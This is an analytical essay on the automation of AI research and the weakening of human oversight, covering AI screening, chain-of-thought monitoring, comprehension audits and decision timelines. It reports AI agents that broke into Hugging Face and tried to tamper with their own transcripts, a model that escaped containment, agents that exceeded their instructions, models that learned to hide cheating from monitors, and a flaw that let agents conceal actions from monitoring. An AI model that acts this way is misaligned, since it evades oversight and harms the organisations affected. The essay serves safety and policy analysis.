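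Screening changes with an AI first could help human reviewers find many more faults. In the last row of the example, people have time to check 750 of the 5,000 changes made each week. Suppose 50 of the changes are faulty. If people choose what to check at random, they will find about seven or eight of the faulty ones. Now suppose an AI screener flags 90% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It passes 293 changes to the reviewers, 45 of them faulty, and they have time to check them all. They would read 6% of the changes and could find six times as many faults as they would by checking at random.

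This example depends on the 90% figure, which nobody can yet confirm in the cases that matter most. Chan and colleagues consider the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. Researchers have worked on it for a decade under the name *scalable oversight*, which means supervising systems that may be better than people at the task in question. Bodkin and colleagues see progress in limited settings but know of no documented case in which a frontier developer uses these methods in production. They argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. A company racing its rivals may instead rely on AI review until someone shows that it is inadequate.

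Screening works well only if the screener makes different mistakes from the system it checks. When one copy of a model reviews another's work, as roon describes, both may have the same blind spots, so the reviewer could miss the first copy's faults and give people false confidence by approving the work. A screener from another developer would help. Copies of a model might also cooperate when their supervisors expect them to check each other. No AI supervisor is known to have done this in July, but 700 agents that should have been working alone joined a common effort.

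AI monitors generally examine agents' actions and, where available, their chain of thought. The chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but it is only a partial record. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that models sometimes write reasons that are misleading or made up afterwards. OpenAI researchers found that training a model not to write about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it (Baker and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025).

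Chan and colleagues also write that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee, citing the source that reports GPT-6's results on OpenAI's research tasks. If the written reasoning of new models reveals less, a screener that caught 90% of faults last year might catch far fewer this year while flagging about as many changes, so the company's daily figures would look the same. To detect the drop, the company would have to keep planting faults and counting how many the screener finds, as in the staged sabotage test, and even that would only cover the kinds of fault its staff had thought of.

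Better models might still be better supervisors, and automated research might produce better methods of supervision. Chan, Padarath and colleagues doubt that supervision will improve as fast as capabilities, because safety is harder to measure. An agent trying to make supervision more reliable has no measure of success as clear as training speed, especially if the systems it studies sometimes hide what they do.

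## Are researchers losing their understanding of the work?

The second half of premise 3 is that people are losing their understanding of AI research as AI systems do more of it. Researchers may stop reading what the systems produce, they may lose the skill to judge it, or the work may become too difficult for any expert to follow. More time would help researchers who have stopped reading, and practice would help those who have lost the skill, but neither would help with work that no expert can follow.

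### People who do not read the output

The fall in human review is the best evidence that people read less, and some laboratory staff describe the same change. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that people are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of research that models drive. He added that he barely looks at raw code. In one of Anthropic's reports, an employee describes days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

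This testimony comes from two people, and neither says how common the problem is. Someone who publishes a statement on AI risk is probably more worried than most colleagues. But both know the work first-hand, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to publish a remark that makes its research look poorly supervised.

Supervisors may also stop paying attention to what they approve when agents ask for permission too often, a problem that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long sequences of them. It recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky and reversible the action is, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable.

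A researcher can skip the code and still understand the work. A laboratory head rarely reads every line, but may know exactly what an experiment tested and why the result is believable. Someone who has stopped reading the code can also start again if they still have the skill.

### People who lose the skill to judge it

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the skill may not last. It covers industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers automate normal operation and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Manual skills fade without practice, and so does knowledge of the process, because people easily recall only what they use often. When something goes wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual but is out of practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that operators who had once run the plants by hand were "riding on their skills,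 which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

Today's AI researchers may be in a similar position, since most of them learnt to build and debug models before agents could do it for them. Bainbridge's argument is also in tension with the Singapore advice to reduce approvals for reliable agents, because she thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might require the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or regular practice on a simulator. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be doing some projects without agents.

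The comparison with plant operators is limited because an operator may have seconds to react, while a researcher can usually stop and study a problem for days. Fast reactions therefore matter much less in research, but knowing how to find the cause of a fault matters in both jobs.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects learning a new skill. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme produced the work, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Each participant had 35 minutes to code two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz they had known about in advance, without using AI.

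The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz. Anthropic's text gives the other group's average as 67%, but its chart shows about 65%. Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which fits the chart better. The overall gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred. But with 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

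The average hides large differences between the people who used AI. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on the AI to check and fix code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
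| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows did about as well as those who worked without AI. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the better programmers may have asked more questions.

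The software engineer Sean Goedecke raises further doubts in *How does AI impact skill formation?* The assistant was GPT-4o, already an old model, and half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping its code. The rest were 25% faster than the group without AI. Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand over, but points out that they may learn more in total if they complete more tasks. If someone learns 75% as much from each task, they break even by doing a third more tasks.

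This reply is more convincing about an engineer's career than about oversight. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers merged about twice as many changes as before. If they learnt 75% as much from each change as they used to, their total learning would have risen by half, but they would have understood each change less well. Finding a safety problem in a change requires someone who understands that change.

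The trial measured how well people learnt something new, so it doesn't show whether experts forget what they know. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it doesn't show what happens over years. The result may still apply to senior researchers, because even an expert is new to a system that an agent wrote last week.

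### Work that no expert could follow

There is little direct evidence that AI research has become too difficult for experts. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites GPQA, a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts with doctorates answer about 65% correctly. The best version of GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% by 2026. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. GPQA also tests the ability to find answers, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

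For now, the evidence from AI research suggests that researchers still understand the work. When agents wrote papers on unpublished research questions, the original authors could tell that the experiments were poorly motivated. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does.

If the work does become too difficult for researchers to understand, however, the problem would be much harder to fix. Bainbridge discussed machines that make decisions because human judgement is not good enough. She called monitoring such a machine "an impossible task", because the person doing it has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting the machine's decisions. As a partial solution, she proposed that the computer work by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. An AI developer that did this would give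 up some of the speed it hoped to gain by automating its research.

### When approval becomes empty

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a *cognitive integrity threshold*, the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep to oversee AI work on it. Below this threshold, people can still click "approve" but cannot tell whether they should, which Lin and colleagues call "empty oversight".

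A supervisor above the threshold can do three things, and being good at one does not make up for lacking another:

- *Verification* means testing an output for unsupported steps and contradictions instead of accepting it because it sounds right.
- *Reconstruction* means working out under time pressure, without an AI summary, why the system did what it did and which assumption failed.
- *Boundary awareness* means recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping or calling for help.

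People can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. A software engineer can forget a language's exact syntax but must know the program's assumptions and how it might fail. To check this, Lin and colleagues suggest planting a bug and asking the engineer to diagnose it without AI.

They also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually. While the AI works normally, its output makes up for whatever its supervisors no longer understand, so tests pass and nobody notices a problem. When an unusual failure requires the supervisors to reconstruct the reasoning, they cannot. More accurate AI might make this worse, because rarer failures give people less practice and fewer signs that they have fallen behind.

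This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues present no new data for it. Nobody has shown that AI research has a sharp threshold, or measured where it lies. If understanding declines gradually, a company could reasonably accept a little less of it to work faster. A regulator might still want a fixed minimum, but would have to set it by judgement, as examiners set a pass mark.

### An oral examination for researchers

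Lin and colleagues do not turn their threshold into a rule for AI developers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield tried to do so in October 2026 with *comprehension audits*, in which researchers explain their work to independent auditors. Each audit covers one contribution, such as a new training recipe, a dataset or a completed experiment. A single contribution may include hundreds of code changes and agent runs.

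The auditors work inside the company for months and study the contribution before they tell the researchers who made it about the audit. They meet the researchers soon afterwards, so that there is little time to cram, for up to about ninety minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed during development. The researchers may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions, and they must disclose anything they learnt only after finishing the work.

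The depth of understanding that auditors expect depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it covers | What the team must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep understanding | Design, software behaviour, and the process the team followed | At least one person can answer any question adequately |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | At least one person shows that the team considered them properly |
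| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

The auditors then give one of three grades. A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything they examined. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap in a less important part or one that arose because a key person left. It fails if it has a serious gap in an important part, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

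The grade measures understanding rather than quality. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with two invented cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a team answers questions about the overall design well but fails a follow-up question. In the other, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure still passes because its members can explain what they left out.

### How many audits are enough?

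Auditors could examine only a sample of contributions. Suppose a fraction f of all contributions would fail an audit. The chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − f)^n, so for a probability P of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

audits, rounded up. For a 99% chance of catching a 25% failure rate, this is ln(0.01)/ln(0.75), or just over 16, so 17 audits. In the following table, the first three rows match the figures of Bodkin and colleagues, and the last applies the same formula to a rarer problem.

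| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Bodkin and colleagues expect two full-time auditors to conduct about two audits a week together. At that rate, 17 audits would take about two months, 90 would take about ten months and 459 would take more than four years. Like random checks of code, random audits would find a widespread problem quickly but a rare one too late. The auditors could find a rare problem sooner by choosing contributions that look suspicious, for example because nobody commented on the code, but they would still need some random audits to estimate the overall failure rate.

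A clean result does not rule out a substantial failure rate. If 10% of contributions would fail, there is still a 17% chance that 17 audits find no failures. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If half of the failing teams bluff successfully, a failure rate of 25% appears to be 12.5%, and the auditors need 35 audits instead of 17.

### Objections to the audits

The audit checks whether researchers understand how they built a model, but does not require them to explain why it behaves as it does beyond what the field knows. The "limited" level in the first of these tables reflects this, which matters because some critics may object that researchers cannot lose their understanding of deep learning, the method behind current AI models, if nobody has ever fully understood it. However, a team could pass the audit while its model had a dangerous tendency that nobody could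 explain. The audit is useful for finding the cause of a problem, but passing it does not show that the model is safe.

Large organisations already rely on knowledge that no single person holds in full. Audits allow for this by letting different people answer different questions. This works as long as somebody understands each part, but AI could leave parts that only a model has examined. Staff turnover has a similar effect, and for important systems Bodkin and colleagues would give a team about two months to relearn what a departing expert knew. However, even if a different team understands each contribution, an audit of one may miss problems that arise when several interact.

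AI might also improve understanding. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira and colleagues (2025) found that personalised AI-made examples of good work can help people learn, though they describe this as proof that it is possible, not that it is typical. The people who questioned the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial also did well. An audit doesn't penalise such learning, provided it happened before the team approved the work. Lin and colleagues warn that following an explanation is easier than reconstructing the reasoning oneself, and an oral examination is a good way to tell whether someone can do both.

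The audits themselves seem to require a modest amount of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of bringing the auditors in and giving them access. METR's four researchers probably spent more than that during their 11 weeks at Anthropic. People at the company would need more time to understand their work well enough to pass, and the audits are meant to make companies give them that time. If agents produce ten times as many contributions, either people will spend far more time studying them or the company will have to slow down.

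The most serious weakness is that nobody has tried the audits at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues admit that a pilot that finds no failures could mean that staff understand their work or that the audit cannot detect when they don't. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to fail its teams. The audits may still help, because experiments from the 1990s found that people check automated advice more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions.

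### What regulators need from insiders

Outsiders learn about research inside AI companies largely from the people who do it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, relied partly on staff interviews. New York's RAISE Act will give companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, and they will have to find out what happened in that time. If the staff involved never understood the work, they may have to ask an AI system to explain it, possibly the same system that caused the incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so an investigator could not simply trust an AI system's explanation.

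The loss of understanding also makes secrecy harder to address. While a few hundred employees know how far automation has gone and what it has produced, a law can require the company to report it, and a worried employee can warn the authorities. Neither would help if the employees don't know. Rules that require human approval would also be weaker. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an international group of scientists, called for no AI system to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A company could meet the approval requirement with a signature from someone who didn't understand what they were signing.

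A regulator could also use failed audits as a trigger. Audits would remain useful after models reach the top score on a benchmark, because auditors examine people and change their questions as the work changes.

Other industries already test the people responsible for dangerous technology. Pilots and operators of American nuclear reactors have to pass licensing examinations, though as Bodkin and colleagues note, these cover systems whose principles engineers understand well. The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, but it doesn't specify how much those people must understand. American bank regulators have long expected banks to document and check the models they use, but their revised 2026 guidance excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing.

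## How much time would decision-makers have?

Premise 4 is that automated research shortens the time available for decisions, perhaps to nothing. Chan and colleagues end their paper with a similar warning: once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Testing this claim requires comparing how long institutions take to respond with the length of the decision window, which runs from the first usable warning to the point after which action no longer helps.

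Decision-makers would have from the first usable warning until a mistake could become irreversible, and both points are hard to date. A warning is usable only if it reaches someone who believes it and has the power to act, and a gradual trend may never produce one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest choosing a starting signal in advance, such as AI systems doing half of the work of machine-learning researchers. The second point is even harder to date, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before a mistake with it becomes irreversible.

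### What a delay costs

A rough calculation is still possible if we count doublings of software quality from the point of full automation. The table uses Chan and colleagues' equation, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, and varies r, the returns to research effort. Each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, where q = 2^(β−λ), so n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − q^n)/(1 − q) months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 4.5 months.

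| Case | Doublings after 12 months | Doublings after 17 months | Months until 2 doublings | Months until 8 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0.8 (β = 1.01), progress slows | 2.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 62 |
| r = 1, today's pace continues | 2.7 | 3.8 | 9 | 36 |
| r = 1.39, with λ capped at 1 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 8 | 20 |
| r = 1.39, published estimate (λ = 1.40) | 3.7 | 8.3 | 8 | 17 |

In the published case, the first year brings about one more doubling than it would at today's pace, equal to about four and a half months of present progress. The next five months bring another 4.6 doublings, equal to about 21 months. Delay therefore matters little at first but a great deal later. The model breaks down after about 19 months, so it cannot describe a two-year delay.

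The last two columns give the length of the window if the warning comes at full automation. If a danger becomes irreversible eight doublings later, governments would have 36 months at today's pace, enough for a law like New York's (22 months) but not for the EU's rules on general-purpose models (at least 44). In the published case they would have 17 months, enough only for a law as quick as California's (12 months).

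If the danger is two doublings away, the window is eight to ten months in every case, less time than any of these laws took. So for nearby dangers, premise 4 holds even if research never accelerates, and a government would have to rely on powers it already had. The dispute about r matters mainly for dangers further off.

These figures assume, among other things, that progress does not jump at full automation. If the pace doubled on the first day, every time in the table would halve, and the published case would reach eight doublings in a little over eight months. Even with r at 0.8, eight doublings would take 31 months, less than the 36 at today's pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models already improve about twice as fast as before makes a quicker start plausible, although the estimate covers only one company and includes more than software progress.

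Decision-makers would have more time if chips for experiments were scarce or if developers could not shorten training runs. Each month of warning before full automation would also add a month. Companies have arguably given such a warning already by publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. Finally, each doubling of software quality does not add a fixed amount of danger. A system that can design a weapon might arrive with the first doubling, or might still not exist after eight.

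### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research nonprofit Forethought, apply the same concern to technology as a whole. They estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply is growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year and the supply of chips available for it grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. Once AI research effort matches human effort, the combined total starts to grow at nearly the AI rate.

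In their model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, or to double roughly every year. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

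The margin is wide enough that moderate errors in the growth rates would not change the answer. The weak point is the assumption that AI systems can replace human researchers across most fields. Until they can, adding more of them speeds up only part of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that they considered parity within a decade or two fairly likely. They gave roughly even odds of a software feedback loop, which their conclusion does not require. Tadepalli's later estimate was similar, at 49%.

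To show how such a pace would affect decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the talks, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

People would not think, learn or negotiate faster as technology accelerated. If everything accelerated equally, history would run the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

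### Choices that expire early

The worked example assumes that governments can act until the dangerous system exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some options disappear sooner. They are replying to people who would work on alignment now and leave most other preparation to future AI. These people reason that a misaligned superhuman AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would take control and make other preparations useless, while an aligned one would solve the remaining problems better than people can now.

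MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left to later AI. Searching for new drugs by hand today achieves little if AI will soon do it far faster. But other problems would arrive before the AI that could handle them. For example, a small group might use AI systems well short of superhuman to seize a government, and the group would then control the better systems that came later.

Other options exist only while nobody knows who will build superhuman AI first. The United States and China could agree that whichever does so will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them, although the expected amount is the same. Both would therefore gain by signing before either has won, because the winner would have no reason to sign.

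An early agreement helps only if it still binds the winner afterwards, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such a promise credible is very hard. The argument also assumes that both countries are unsure who will win. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*). A government that believes this has less reason to make an agreement that would protect it if it lost.

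The argument from slow human processes is stronger, because anyone can check the dates. Treaties take years to negotiate, and political leaders and company chiefs usually hold office for years. If full automation arrived at the end of 2028, as Clark thinks more likely than not, the US president elected that November, before the acceleration began, would normally be in office for all 17 months of the published case. Early precedents can also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major treaty on outer space has governed for nearly 60 years with little change, and countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons.

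Leaving a problem for later AI to solve still takes preparation. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, civil servants in the United States and Britain who handled sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models. If procurement and secrecy rules stay as they were, officials may lack AI advice when they most need it.

### Threats that speed up more than defences

The window also shrinks if AI speeds up attacks more than it speeds up protection. Chan and colleagues use the example of viruses and vaccines. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that an attacker needs 12 months to design a virus, and that defenders need 12 months to design a vaccine and another 12 to test, make and administer it.

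If AI makes design ten times faster, the vaccine arrives about 13 months after the virus instead of 24, which helps against any single virus. But the attacker can now design a new virus every five weeks, or eleven in the time defenders need for one vaccine, up from two. Faster vaccine design cannot close this gap, though measures that work against many viruses might. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiles of protective equipment, germ-killing ultraviolet light in buildings, and systems to detect new pathogens. These take years to put in place, so governments would have to begin before the warning.

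Chan and colleagues expect a more even contest in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly digital, though they note that organisations can be slow to apply repairs. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that during a security test it had found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The root cause was fixed in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security hole, but no new version came out at the time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Programs that used Brotli therefore remained exposed for months.

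Chan and colleagues worry that models able to help with biological weapons could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. The order matters more when progress is faster, because a developer has less time to fix the safeguards before the next model.

### The evidence dilemma

The window for decisions may be short, but acting early also carries risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too soon may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

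Bengio and colleagues give an example of a rule that could become outdated. Some governments use the amount of computing power that went into training a model to decide whether it needs special care. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a model use more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

Collecting the evidence takes time too. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that after the first edition of the report came out in January 2025, its leaders concluded that a yearly report was too slow and published an interim update. Acceleration would make studies of a fixed length less useful. In the published case of the worked example, a six-month study that began at full automation would report after 1.4 doublings. One that began 11 months later would report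 after more than five, and its results would describe systems that developers had long since replaced.

The dilemma is milder for precautions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with added safeguards, without waiting for proof either way. A long halt to research would be far more disruptive, so governments would need stronger evidence for it, which may come too late.

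### How quickly companies stopped in 2026

Developers' pauses show that an organisation can respond quickly when it can both find a problem and stop the work. OpenAI halted some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Condon dates the halt to July, and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported it on 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

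The second halt was faster. An OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates this to 20 September, and its headline adds that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. These dates imply that the pause began on the day of the escape.

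OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Condon reports, and said it expected to pause again in future. During the halt, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from their closed environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI then fixed.

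The restart took place on 1 October, but the public did not learn of it until 23 October. A regulator relying on public statements would have had six days between the announcement and the restart to judge whether the new safeguards were good enough, without knowing the deadline. The company responded within hours, but nobody outside it had a realistic chance to check its decision.

Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. Anthropic found its own three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. These incidents all left traces on other organisations' systems, whereas a gradual acceleration of research inside a company would not.

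Anthropic later delayed training too. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up part of the lost time.

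Six weeks is about a third of the doubling time at the start of the worked example. That is useful for repairs (Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems), but it gives a legislature little of the time it would need.

A second measure could matter more if research accelerates. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. At today's speed a two-week wait hardly slows anything. But a fixed wait also sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, which limits the rounds of self-improvement in a year to 26 with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. In the published case the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so by then the 14-day wait would last about as long as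 the doubling. The limit depends on how a new model is defined, since a company that keeps improving the same one might never have to wait.

A pause can also delay progress instead of preventing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster progress on algorithms now would leave less room for software gains once AI does the research, spreading the change over a longer period. By the same reasoning, a long halt in algorithm research while companies kept adding chips could make the later acceleration steeper. A six-week pause is probably too short for this to matter.

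### Reasons to expect more time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict much slower change. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy. The speed of the last two depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, for example, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads in the same way, most of its effects will take decades to arrive, and institutions will have time to adapt.

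Slow diffusion is a strong reply where the harm depends on wide adoption, as with job losses, but a much weaker one for AI research itself. Developers can use their own systems and know their own workflows well. Chan and colleagues add that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, so companies may automate it before most other work. The break-in at Hugging Face also did not require any customer to adopt anything. Slow diffusion therefore gives decision-makers more time to address some dangers, but not loss of control inside a developer.

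Physical limits are another reason for delay. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and legal approval all take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that progress is an average over many fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow ones in medicine. They also expect AI to design much better experiments and to reuse old data. But the time decision-makers have depends on how fast the dangerous fields move, and some of those need laboratories. A century of progress in mathematics would raise the average without making most weapons easier to build.

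AI may also become superhuman in one field at a time. Chan and colleagues think this could give society more time to respond, and mention cybersecurity and mathematics as possible early cases. Early success in one field can warn people about the others, as the incidents of 2026 have. But cybersecurity is one of the dangerous fields, so a warning there comes with some of the harm.

Safety research might accelerate along with other AI research. During OpenAI's September pause, the company's agents found and helped to close escape routes within 11 days, which is a small piece of evidence for this. An outside check took longer. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that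 OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

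## Does the speed problem justify a risk category of its own?

Even if research automation speeds up AI progress, institutions respond slowly, supervision weakens and the time for decisions shrinks (premises 1 to 4), it doesn't follow that a law or a company's safety framework should treat automation as a separate risk. The shortage of time is a good reason to make developers report on automation and to prepare measures in advance. It is a weaker reason for duties that apply only to automation, because a general limit on the pace of progress would address the same problem. Weakening supervision is a better argument for those duties.

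### The case from timing

Faster research would bring many dangers forward at once. Suppose that four dangers, such as a model that can design a new virus, arrive after two, four, six and eight doublings of software quality. Real dangers would not be so evenly spaced. The table uses the earlier worked example to show how long after full automation each of the four would arrive.

| Danger | Months, at today's pace | Months, in the published case (r = 1.39) |
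| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 9 | 8 |
| Second | 18 | 13 |
| Third | 27 | 15 |
| Fourth | 36 | 17 |

Legislatures often act only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a legislature starts work when the first danger appears and needs 12 months to pass a general law, about as long as California took. At today's pace the law applies from month 21, in time for the third and fourth dangers. In the published case it applies from month 20, after all four have arrived. A narrower law against the first danger would not cover the other three.

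Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The idea that automating AI research is a "meta risk", one that amplifies all the others, came up in 18 interviews. The fear that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17. One researcher at a frontier company called automation "kind of like a superset worry".

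Another reason to regulate automation directly is that a rule that applies when a company releases a model may never apply to the models that matter most. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Those who expected internal use most often said that release would help competitors and that chips are scarce. One of them guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise take $1,000,000 in salaries. Others thought companies would have to sell their best models because investors expect revenue. Kwon and Casper found that current laws give the authorities little information about models in internal use.

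Automation also gives early warning. For years before full automation, a company can track how much of its research AI does, whereas the first sign that a model can help with a weapon may come from a test of the finished model. A rule about automation would also cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of known harms cannot.

### Would a limit on pace do instead?

The timing argument applies to fast progress, whatever causes it. Suppose one company's models improve at three times today's pace because AI does the research, and a rival matches that pace by buying far more chips and hiring thousands of people. Legislators have equally little time to respond to either. A company might also automate all its research and only keep to the present trend, a possibility IFP takes seriously. The timing argument gives no reason to burden that company.

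A defender of the category could reply that the rival will run out of money, staff or chips, while each of the first company's advances speeds up the next. Automation may be the only cause that could sustain a tenfold pace. This is a good reason to watch automation closely, but it doesn't show that a general limit on pace would fail. If nothing else can produce such speed, the limit would rarely affect companies that haven't automated their research, and regulators would not have to decide what counts as automation.

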